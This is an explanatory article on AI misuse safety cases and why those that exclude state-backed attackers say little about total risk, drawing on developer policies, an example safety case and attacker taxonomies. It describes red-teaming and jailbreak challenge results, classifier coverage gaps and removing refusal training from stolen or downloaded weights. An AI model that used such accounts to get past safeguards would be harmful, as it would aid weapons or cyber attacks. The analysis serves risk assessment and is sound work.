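# AI misuse safety arguments that exclude state actors, and what they say about total risk

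## What is a misuse safety argument, and what does it mean to exclude an attacker?

A misuse safety argument is a developer's case that people who try to use an AI model for harm will not raise risk above a stated level. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies that build the most capable models make such arguments mainly about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the arguments cover only particular kinds of attacker, often a lone person with little training. The developer makes no claim about other attackers, who usually include the weapons programs and intelligence services of states.

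*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This definition excludes accidents caused by a model and cases where a model knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. Misuse therefore requires a person who intends harm, so it matters a great deal which people the developer has in mind.

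### Safety cases and their two forms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The reader presumes the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The method comes from older industries. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, and car makers, health care and high-rise building have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

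*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts. The objective is the condition that makes the system safe enough. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument is a chain of claims that, if all true, imply that the developer has met the objective. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results and expert reviews. The scope specifies the conditions under which the safety case holds: which system, which safeguards and who has access. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, so almost anyone might misuse it.

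Engineers have long complained that a safety case can give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the industry term "paper safety" for a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Narrowing the scope is an easy way to produce such a document, because every sentence in it can still be correct.

Shah and colleagues describe two forms of misuse safety argument. In an inability argument, the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and concludes that it cannot help an attacker enough to matter. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could help an attacker but argues that safeguards prevent it from doing so. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions another approach,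 making society harder to hurt, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Both forms depend on an assumed attacker. Whether a model "cannot help enough to matter" depends on whom it is helping, because a model too weak to get a beginner through a weapons project might still save a specialist some months. The dependence is easier to see in a safeguards argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one for an imaginary developer. The developer pays a red team, people who attack the system on its maker's behalf, to extract answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they need. It adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans. Then it estimates how many novices would still persist and how often they would succeed.

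The argument depends on the red team being more competent, on average, than the novices it stands in for. Otherwise, the recorded hours can't be used to estimate what a real attacker would face, and nobody would expect this premise to hold for an intelligence service. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers do, so they give the red team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They add that relating red-team results to overall risk needs more research.

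### Baseline, added and residual risk

Every such argument involves four quantities, which a burglary example can help distinguish. Suppose burglars steal $200,000 worth of goods from a town in an average year. Amateurs steal $40,000 of this, and one professional crew steals the other $160,000. A tool-hire shop plans to open in the town and rent out angle grinders, which can cut through locks.

Baseline risk is the expected harm from each class of attacker if the shop never opens, which is $40,000 from amateurs and $160,000 from the crew. With no checks at the counter, expected losses would rise to $70,000 from amateurs and $170,000 from the crew. This $40,000 rise is the added risk, which much of the literature calls marginal risk. Uplift is the help that a grinder gives a burglar beyond what his other tools give. It is large for an amateur with a screwdriver and small for a crew with a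 van full of equipment. If the shop asks for identification and a deposit, most amateurs give up, and expected losses to them fall to $42,000. The crew has forged papers and rents as before. Residual risk is the added risk from all attackers that remains with the checks in place, which is $2,000 from amateurs plus $10,000 from the crew.

The shopkeeper can now truthfully say that the checks hold the added risk from amateurs to $2,000 a year. But the added risk for the whole town is six times that, and the people this statement leaves out account for four-fifths of the town's total risk of $212,000 (baseline and residual together). Similarly, a misuse safety argument that excludes some attackers can be true of everyone it covers and still leave a reader knowing little about total risk, because the total also depends on how dangerous the excluded attackers already are and how much the model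 adds for them. The exclusion doesn't necessarily hide any added risk, though. If the crew already owns better grinders and has no use for the shop, residual risk is $2,000, even though the crew still commits most of the burglary.

Percentage increases are misleading here. Without checks, the shop raises the crew's takings by about 6 percent and the amateurs' by 75 percent, but with checks, the crew accounts for much more of the added risk than the amateurs do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for this reason, and notes that a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

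The choice of baseline is also less settled than the example suggests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, measure marginal risk against existing models as well as other technologies. Including existing models in the baseline makes each new model look less harmful, because the previous one already added most of the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could then grow exponentially from release to release while every developer reports a small increase. For a decision about one model, the natural baseline is the harm to expect if that model stays unreleased and everything else remains available. But a developer who uses this baseline should also track cumulative risk across releases.

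Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. This result covers only novices and their accuracy on set tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer and better-defended victims. A hacking unit could therefore use a model to launch many more attacks even if the model did not improve its skill.

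The baseline for comparison also matters. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This baseline is sensible for a member of the public, but it could overstate how much a model helps a state, which has tools that are not public. The word "uplift" also implies an improvement that trials do not always find, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

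### A ladder of attackers

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, drew up a five-level scale of attackers for AI companies that want to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scale for trade secrets. The scale's figures describe one operation against one company, and a biological weapons project would have different ones, but they give a sense of how widely attackers differ. In the table below, the novice's budget comes from Clymer and colleagues and the other figures from RAND's scale.

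| Rung | Who | Money and time | Other tools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A person or small group with little relevant expertise | Under $30,000; weeks or months | What anyone can buy or download |
| Skilled individual | One person who is broadly capable in the field | Up to $10,000; several weeks | Personal equipment |
| Funded group | About ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million; several months | Substantial infrastructure of its own |
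| Proxy | A group or contractor outside government that acts with a state's money, direction or tolerance | From a funded group's means up to about $10 million and a year | Its own, plus whatever the state lends |
| State program | A government's own military, intelligence or weapons effort, with the institutes that work for it | From 100 people for a year on $10 million to 1,000 people for years on $1 billion | Legal cover, intercepted communications, methods years ahead of published work |

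The skilled individual and the novice differ in expertise. The skilled individual has less money only because the two figures come from different sources with different purposes. Zhang argues that an attacker's prior knowledge determines how much the model has to contribute. It supplies missing knowledge to someone without training, while an expert needs only marginal help and uses the model as a collaborator or to work faster. A trial with second-year undergraduates will not detect the kind of help an expert gets.

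Money buys laboratory space, staff and computation. Zhang cites the AI Security Institute's finding that larger budgets for running a model are associated with higher success rates on hacking tasks. A patient attacker can learn from failed attempts or wait for someone else to publish a way around the safeguards. RAND points out that states build capabilities once and reuse them, so each additional attack costs them far less than its full price would suggest. A state program therefore has the least need for a commercial model but is also best placed to exploit whatever the model does add. Public evidence is weakest for these attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

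RAND acknowledges that ranking attackers on a single scale is a simplification. Zhang instead uses six separate attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. One of his example profiles is a radicalized graduate researcher who works alone on less than $1,000 but has training in microbiology, months of available time and the use of a university laboratory. Groups can also fit a single scale poorly. By Zhang's figures, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin program. That is far more than the budget RAND assigns to a funded group and more than it assigns to most state operations.

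Insiders do not form a separate level of attacker. An insider is anyone whose job already gives them access that others would have to gain, whether to an AI company's systems or to a laboratory's restricted materials. RAND places insiders on its middle level, beside crime syndicates, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. But a disgruntled employee with the same access could be acting alone, as a skilled individual, or for a government, as part of a state program. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden tampering in AI systems, lists insider recruitment among the methods of nation states.

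### What an exclusion can mean

When a developer leaves state programs out of a misuse safety argument, the omission can stand for three quite different statements.

"This attacker gains nothing from the model" is a claim about uplift, and it needs evidence. In the town, the crew already owns better grinders. If the claim is right, the model adds no risk through this attacker, and the developer loses nothing by leaving him out. The outline by Clymer and colleagues states that the assistant can pose risks of the relevant kind only by helping novices along one particular pathway, and the full version uses expert assessment of capability tests to support the claim that no other pathway matters. An exclusion of this sort belongs in the argument, where a reviewer can attack it. A developer who writes "novices only" into the scope assumes the same thing without having to show it. The evidence would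 also have to come from tests with experts, and showing that they gain little would not be enough, because a small gain on a very large baseline can add more risk than the safeguards remove elsewhere.

A developer may instead exclude an attacker because it cannot stop them. It then accepts that the model may help the attacker and that its safeguards would not hold. This is often realistic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some of the security measures needed against the most capable states might be out of a company's reach without government help. Their subject is theft, but it bears on misuse because a state that steals the weights can run the model without monitoring or account bans. Excluding the attacker does not reduce the risk. All the risk the model adds through this attacker remains part of the residual risk, and somebody has to estimate it.

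A developer may exclude an attacker on the grounds that stopping them is someone else's duty. The police deal with professional burglars, and governments deal with hostile states, using spies, sanctions and armies that no company has. This division of labor is sensible, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, and it works only if the other party knows about the job and is doing it. Risk managers keep a register that lists an owner for every risk, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A developer who excludes an attacker for this reason should be able to name the owner and say what that owner has been told about the model.

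A developer may well believe all of these statements about different states, but one should not be used in place of another. Proof that a company could never keep out a determined intelligence service is not evidence that the service would gain nothing, and a government's duty to deter an attack does not make the attack less likely to succeed. Readers often can't tell which statement a developer intends. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that several name the harm the developer fears but never describe the attacker.

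## Which attackers do AI developers' published arguments leave out, and on what grounds?

Anthropic's documents exclude state attackers in different places for different reasons. In May 2025 the company released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has a deployment standard covering people who use the model through Anthropic's products and a security standard covering people who might steal its weights. Anthropic published an argument for each standard. The deployment argument excludes states by implication, while the security argument explicitly excludes most state attackers.

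### States left out by implication

The deployment standard requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Taken literally, this covers every attacker. Anthropic rejects this reading in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), because the burdens of guarding against every path to harm could outweigh the benefits and draw effort away from other safety work. It aims instead to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help individuals obtain and use such weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths.

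The attacker on these paths has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The project takes weeks or months and requires dozens of answers from the model, so the attacker needs a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic therefore trained classifiers to make universal jailbreaks rare, and it pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one.

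Anthropic lists seven ways an attacker might get help despite the safeguards, and none of them mentions a state. The argument also leaves out experts, because it assumes an attacker who needs long tutoring. An expert team might need only a few missing answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower when a little guidance is enough or when the attacker pursues a weapon by a route it didn't focus on. Both conditions are more likely to apply to a weapons institute than to a science graduate.

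The test results are also less reassuring when the attacker is a state. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours each. That is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but the smallest state operation on RAND's scale has 100 people for a year.

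Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to find a private jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other testers did, since the company can close a gap once it knows of it. The argument is weaker against a team that keeps its methods secret and looks for weaknesses that hobbyists miss. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, gives some reason to doubt this argument. The company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. It had also found none in private forums, but it could not tell whether that meant there were none, and the jailbreaks that testers reported had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

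Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy behind both standards, states the exclusion more openly, describing the standards as protecting against misuse and theft "by non-state adversaries". It requires them because a model that helps people with basic training "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this kind of damage. That is a sensible reason to start with novices, since there are many of them and few could succeed without help. But it doesn't apply to a state that already has a weapons program, because helping that state doesn't add to the number of capable attackers, however much more damage the model enables it to do.

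Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders can't check whether the company considered state programs and judged them unlikely, or never considered them for this argument.

### States excluded outright

The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers it covers, including activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by developing a new method of attack or recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. A state that wanted a leading model would probably target Anthropic specifically, and so fall under the exclusion.

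Anthropic's stated ground for excluding these attackers is that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". To test this, its policy required Anthropic to confirm, before releasing any model under ASL-3, that the model did not need the stricter protections of ASL-4. One threshold for ASL-4, called CBRN-4, was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. If a model fell below that threshold, such a program would gain little from it, and Anthropic would have less reason to defend the weights against states. The company determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

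This exclusion has better grounds than a bare scope statement, but the test doesn't quite match the claim. A model could give a state program meaningful help that falls short of substantial. The threshold concerned moderately resourced programs, whereas the excluded attackers include the best-resourced ones. It also covered only CBRN weapons, although a thief could use stolen weights for other purposes too. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyber operations, only a promise of ongoing assessment. A later section uses evidence from tests with experts to examine whether states really do gain little.

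Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion of insiders in the same month. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

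Anthropic judged that the employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk, again partly because there were few of them. The weapons threat it was considering also requires many people to have an unguarded model, and a jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than a theft. That reasoning suits a threat that depends on wide availability, but a state that wanted a private copy would need only one such employee.

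### How the policy's scope changed

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy clarified which attackers the security standard covered, and the March 2025 version added CBRN-4, the threshold for state programs. Anthropic expected a model that crossed CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 protections against both misuse and theft, but left the content of those protections to a future update. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead. The new version replaced lists of controls for future safety levels with recommendations for what argument a developer should make at each level of capability, including which attackers the argument should address.

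The Risk Report that Anthropic published that month divides chemical and biological weapons into two threat models:

- **Known weapons.** The attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic relies on safeguards and rates the risk as "very low but not negligible". Its defenses against theft of the weights again exclude sophisticated insiders and attackers with a state's backing.
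- **Novel weapons.** The attackers are moderately resourced programs, including teams with expert support. Anthropic relies on an inability argument, judging that its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet give such a program substantial help. It rates the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

A state program to make a known weapon fits neither threat model, because it has too many resources for the first and too little novelty for the second. Anthropic may have assumed that states can already make known weapons without help, but that would be another claim about uplift, and the Risk Report's threat models do not spell it out. Leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons has a similar effect. Anthropic set them aside because a lack of materials limits their development more than a lack of knowledge, and added that it was working with the US Department of Energy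 on nuclear risks. A shortage of materials is a strong reason to worry less about amateurs, but a weaker one for a state with its own nuclear industry.

Anthropic also had less support for its inability argument about novel weapons than for its safeguards argument about known ones. It had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help would matter most to a well-resourced program. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biological engineering that Anthropic used as a harmless stand-in for weapons design, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. The company called the test a weak signal because nobody knew what score would correspond to real danger. High scores like this make it harder to rule out that a state would gain much, though they do not show that it would.

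Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, defines the stronger attacker by its resources, whereas the earlier CBRN-4 threshold had named state programs. A model crosses the new threshold if it could replace scarce expertise for a "well-resourced team", regardless of who runs it, letting the team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programs. This definition covers a wealthy sect or a proxy, which CBRN-4 did not mention, but the example team has far less money than the billion-dollar programs at the top of RAND's scale.

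Version 3.4 also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two cover different attackers. For known weapons, it recommends that developers argue that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, the recommended argument is that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic does not say it expects to meet this recommendation. Its more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying pathways, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

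Anthropic explicitly mentions the strongest states only at the level where AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. There, it recommends an argument that covers all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The recommendation also adds a new ground for excluding attackers from the security requirements, that they are themselves subject to a credible safety regime. Two states bound by such a regime would not have to count as threats to each other's model weights. None of the policy's four thresholds deals specifically with cyberattacks by users, so the policy does not separately define which attackers to consider for them.

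### Wider biology safeguards in 2026

Later models made it harder to argue that sophisticated attackers gain little. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 could beat experts on some biology tasks. Anthropic also found in tests that the model could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", with capabilities not available elsewhere. The company therefore tightly limited what Fable 5 would do in biology, including work that can serve either medicine or weapons.

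Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains the limits partly by the kind of attacker the company has in mind. Sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Citing the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, Anthropic says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and adds that access to the "raw capabilities" of frontier models could accelerate these programs.

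In May 2025, Anthropic excluded the most capable state attackers from its security standard because it expected that the model would not meaningfully help them. The 2026 statement concerns a much stronger model and says only that acceleration is possible, so it doesn't show that the earlier judgment was wrong. But a developer who believes that its model could accelerate a state's weapons program can no longer exclude that state by arguing that it gains nothing. The developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop the state, or accept the remaining risk and estimate it. In explaining the Fable 5 limits, Anthropic expresses concern about states but doesn't claim that the safeguards would withstand them.

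Covering sophisticated attackers also changes what the safeguards must block. A novice who needs step-by-step instructions will probably have to ask for something recognizably dangerous. A specialist can split a project into questions that a vaccine researcher might also ask, so a classifier that stops the specialist will stop some vaccine researchers too. Users of Fable 5 complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and sometimes ended their sessions mid-task. In August, Anthropic lifted some of its restrictions on biology. Its coverage of sophisticated attackers therefore depends partly on how much it is willing to inconvenience scientists.

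Anthropic has also tried to improve its testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty program combined. It hoped that this could help it "stay ahead of even state-sponsored threat actors", and it declared the goal complete in October after building an automated system. The comparison with several hundred bounty participants shows that Anthropic can test against a stronger simulated attacker than before, but nobody has measured how the system compares with a state's team.

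The safeguards also had a gap in their coverage of the attackers they were meant to stop. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed that its biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's own threat models. An argument that covers novices therefore applies only to routes where the safeguards are running. A state could also have gained access through this route by placing someone with a vendor.

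### Other developers' frameworks

Other companies define their attackers more briefly. The table compares Anthropic's arguments with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025).

| Developer | Covered attackers | Excluded attackers | Stated ground |
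|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, deployment (2025) | People with basic technical training who need weeks or months of guidance | States and expert teams, by implication | Other paths are less likely, and covering all of them would cost too much |
| Anthropic, security (2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, untargeted state hacking | States that target the company, about ten comparable groups, sophisticated insiders | The model would not meaningfully help the states and groups; the few insiders matter little to the risk |
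| OpenAI | Novices making known biological or chemical weapons; at a higher threshold, experts developing novel ones | States not named | None in the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources, for CBRN weapons | Highly resourced attackers, by implication | None in the threshold |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers, for theft of the model | States, by implication | None in the commitment |
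| Meta | State and non-state attackers, both considered in its threat modeling | None named | None needed |

OpenAI sorts attackers by expertise and Google DeepMind sorts them by resources, so they classify a state laboratory differently. The laboratory's scientists could count as experts under OpenAI's higher threshold if they were developing a novel weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold would probably exclude the laboratory because of its budget, whatever it was making. Neither definition includes a reason for its cutoff.

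Meta's statement is the broadest, but a developer can include states in its threat modeling and still have no safeguard that would stop them. This mattered in practice for Meta because it had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A state that downloads a model can remove its refusal training, and it avoids the other safeguards just as it would with stolen weights.

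## How much can an argument about some attackers say about total risk?

A developer that tests its safeguards against novices usually wants to conclude more broadly that releasing the model will not raise risk too much. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues sets out every step from those tests to that conclusion, so a reader can see where it excludes other attackers and work out how that affects the conclusion.

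### The example safety case

Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Their case has a top claim, C0, and three claims that support it:

- **C0:** The assistant does not raise risk of a given class above a threshold T, measured in expected harm such as deaths per year.
- **C1:** The assistant cannot add risk of this class except by helping novices along one particular pathway.
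- **C2:** If the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures, the assistant will not add more than T on that pathway.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

An attempt counts only if the novice, who has less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks on it.

Most of the paper concerns C2, which the developer supports with an "uplift model". This is a formula for the added risk on the novice pathway:

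U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) is the expected yearly harm with the assistant deployed behind its safeguards, and R(none) is the expected yearly harm with no assistant.

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage when an attempt succeeds. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over patient and impatient novices. (The paper prints a different curve in R(none), the one for an assistant without safeguards, or p_pre. This is a slip. The paper's own definitions call for p_none, and with p_pre the uplift could never be positive.)

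Safeguards enter the model as lost time. The red team's results give an evasion cost, E(n), which is the time a novice needs to get n harmful requests past the safeguards. If a novice would otherwise make Q requests a day, then n requests take n/Q days without safeguards and n/Q + E(n) days with them. The model assumes that the novice ends up with the same chance of success either way:

p_post(n/Q + E(n)) = p_pre(n/Q)

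Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, each lasting 30 days, and a success kills 1,000 people on average. With no assistant, 1 percent of attempts succeed, so R(none) is 100 deaths a year. With an unguarded assistant, 5 percent succeed, causing 500 deaths a year. Now suppose safeguards force each novice to spend 20 of the 30 days looking for jailbreaks. Novices then make only as much progress as they would in ten days with the unguarded assistant, and 2 percent of attempts succeed. R(post) is then 200 deaths a year and U is 100. The safeguards cut the added risk from 400 deaths a year to 100, or by 75 percent.

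The paper lists six assumptions behind the model and says that some are false, though a developer can compensate with cautious inputs. Several fit novices much better than states: that the number of attempts is fixed, that each attempt is independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. A state program can have a hundred people work on a jailbreak at once and reuse what they learn in later projects. It might also ask the assistant for help making a weapon more damaging rather than finishing it sooner, which would raise D. A developer therefore can't estimate the risk from states by putting a larger budget into the same formula.

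The procedures behind C2 also depend on slow attackers. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In the paper's simulation, risk takes about three months to pass T after a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards, because novices still need a long time to finish their projects. A specialist who needed only a few answers could get them before the developer responded. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can lead to serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

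### How much rests on C1

C1 allows the developer to ignore everyone except novices. The paper lists only one kind of evidence for it, expert assessment of dangerous capability tests, but lists five pieces of evidence that the red team is a good enough substitute for novices, including how the developer recruits and pays its members. The imbalance is understandable in a paper about evaluating safeguards, and the AI Security Institute, which co-wrote it, presents its approach as one path among several. But a developer that copied the structure would have detailed evidence about novices and only a single expert judgment about everyone else.

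States could also undermine C3. The paper supports C3 partly by stating that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A state that stole the weights could remove them from its own copy, so C3 contains a second, smaller exclusion.

The version of C1 above comes from the paper's summary, but the full safety case has a weaker one, in which the novice pathway is the only way the assistant can raise risk *above the threshold*. Other pathways can then add risk as long as each stays below T, so C0 no longer follows. If T is 5, an assistant could add 4 through novices and 4 through states. C2 and the weaker C1 would both be true, but the total would be 8.

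Even with the stronger wording, the argument can support C0 no more strongly than it supports C1. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of a cyber misuse case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95 percent confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent. If experts are 80 percent confident in C1, red-teaming for C2 cannot raise the argument's support for C0 above 80 percent. C0 might still be true if C1 failed, because the excluded attackers might gain very little, but the argument would not have shown it.

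Developers probably can't avoid the problem by relying on safeguards alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects safeguards arguments to keep depending on some claims about what a model cannot do. C1, the claim that the model cannot give meaningful help to anyone outside the covered group, is one of these, so it needs the kind of evidence a developer would gather for an inability argument.

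### Splitting the added risk

Suppose C1 is false and excluded attackers do gain something. Let s be their share of the added risk before safeguards, and let r be the fraction by which safeguards cut the covered attackers' part. If the safeguards do nothing to excluded attackers, total added risk falls by

r × (1 − s)

However good the safeguards are, they can't reduce the total by more than 1 − s.

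Suppose a model would add 10 units of expected harm a year through covered attackers and 40 through excluded ones, so that s is 80 percent. Safeguards that stop 90 percent of the covered harm reduce it to 1 unit. Total harm falls by only 18 percent, from 50 to 41, and even perfect safeguards against covered attackers would leave 40. If T is 5, the developer can truthfully say that covered attackers add less than the threshold, even though the model adds about eight times that threshold in total.

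Now suppose that only the excluded attackers are different. They are states that already cause 400 units of expected harm a year, far more than novices do, but the model adds just 1 unit to this. It again adds 10 units to the harm from novices, which safeguards cut to 1. The total added harm falls from 11 units to 2, which is within the threshold.

| | States gain a lot | States gain little |
|---|---|---|
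| Added by covered attackers, before and after safeguards | 10 → 1 | 10 → 1 |
| Added by excluded attackers | 40 | 1 |
| Total added risk, before and after | 50 → 41 | 11 → 2 |
| Fall in the total | 18% | 82% |
| Excluded share, before and after | 80% → 98% | 9% → 50% |
| Covered part within T = 5? | Yes | Yes |
| Total within T = 5? | No | Yes |

The figures for the covered attackers are the same in both columns. A developer could publish the same red-team results and uplift calculation in either situation, and a reader with only those documents could not tell which situation applied.

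### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that states dominate misuse risk could mean that they cause most of the baseline harm, most of the added risk before safeguards, or most of the residual risk after safeguards. In the right-hand column, where states gain little, they cause most of the baseline harm but only 9 percent of the added risk. After safeguards, they account for half of the residual risk, although they are no more dangerous than before.

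The baseline share helps governments decide where to put their defenses. A developer needs the share of added risk to choose which attackers its safeguards should address. The share of residual risk helps it decide what to work on next, but a high share is a poor warning sign, because good safeguards raise it automatically. If safeguards stopped novices completely, excluded attackers would account for 100 percent of the residual risk even if they added almost no risk. Whether C0 holds depends on the absolute amounts of risk.

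An attacker group's share of cyber risk can change greatly depending on who has access to an AI model. The cyber risk model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides about $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among five tiers of attacker, with nation-state operators at the top. The top two tiers cause 18 percent of this baseline damage, but less than 1 percent of the harm that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers, the total added harm would fall from about $68 billion to $0.32 billion. By the paper's figures, the top two tiers' share of added harm would rise about tenfold, to nearly 4 percent, though the amount they added would fall by about 95 percent.

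These shares follow from the paper's assumptions, including that a model at this level does not materially help nation-state operations. If the top two tiers instead gained a tenth of their baseline, and the other figures stayed the same, they would account for about 12 percent of the added harm under public access and almost two-thirds under vetted access. Anterola and colleagues rate better evidence on this point as low in importance because the top tiers' share of harm is small. That reasoning is circular, since the small share results from the assumption that the evidence would test. Their figures for elite attacks also describe extra attempts by less skilled newcomers, most of whom fail, so these figures don't measure what an existing state operator would gain.

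### Effects on excluded attackers, and rare extremes

The formula r × (1 − s) leaves out any effect of safeguards on excluded attackers, so it may understate the fall in total risk. A developer that makes no claim about states may still slow them down by banning accounts or blocking obvious requests. If safeguards cut the excluded part of the risk by a fraction q, the total falls by r × (1 − s) + q × s. In the example where excluded attackers add 40, a 25 percent cut would bring their part down to 30 and the total to 31, a fall of 38 percent instead of 18. Bringing the total within T would require cutting the excluded part to 4, so the safeguards would have to work as well against states as they do against novices.

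Nobody has good measurements of q. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetted access removes 99.9 percent of the added harm from the lowest tier and 91 percent from the highest, because states can pose as legitimate customers. They assume that ordinary safety filters remove 40 percent from the lowest tier and 55 percent from the highest. They describe all these numbers as uncited guesses for auditors to check.

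A different problem is that the uplift model multiplies by an average damage, D, which for a catastrophic attack can depend almost entirely on extreme events that have never happened. Suppose four equally credible experts put the excluded attackers' added risk at 1, 1, 2 and 156. The total would be within the threshold using their median, 1.5, but far above it using their mean, 40. The mean is the relevant figure because C0 is a claim about expected harm, but the result then depends on one expert's view of an extreme event.

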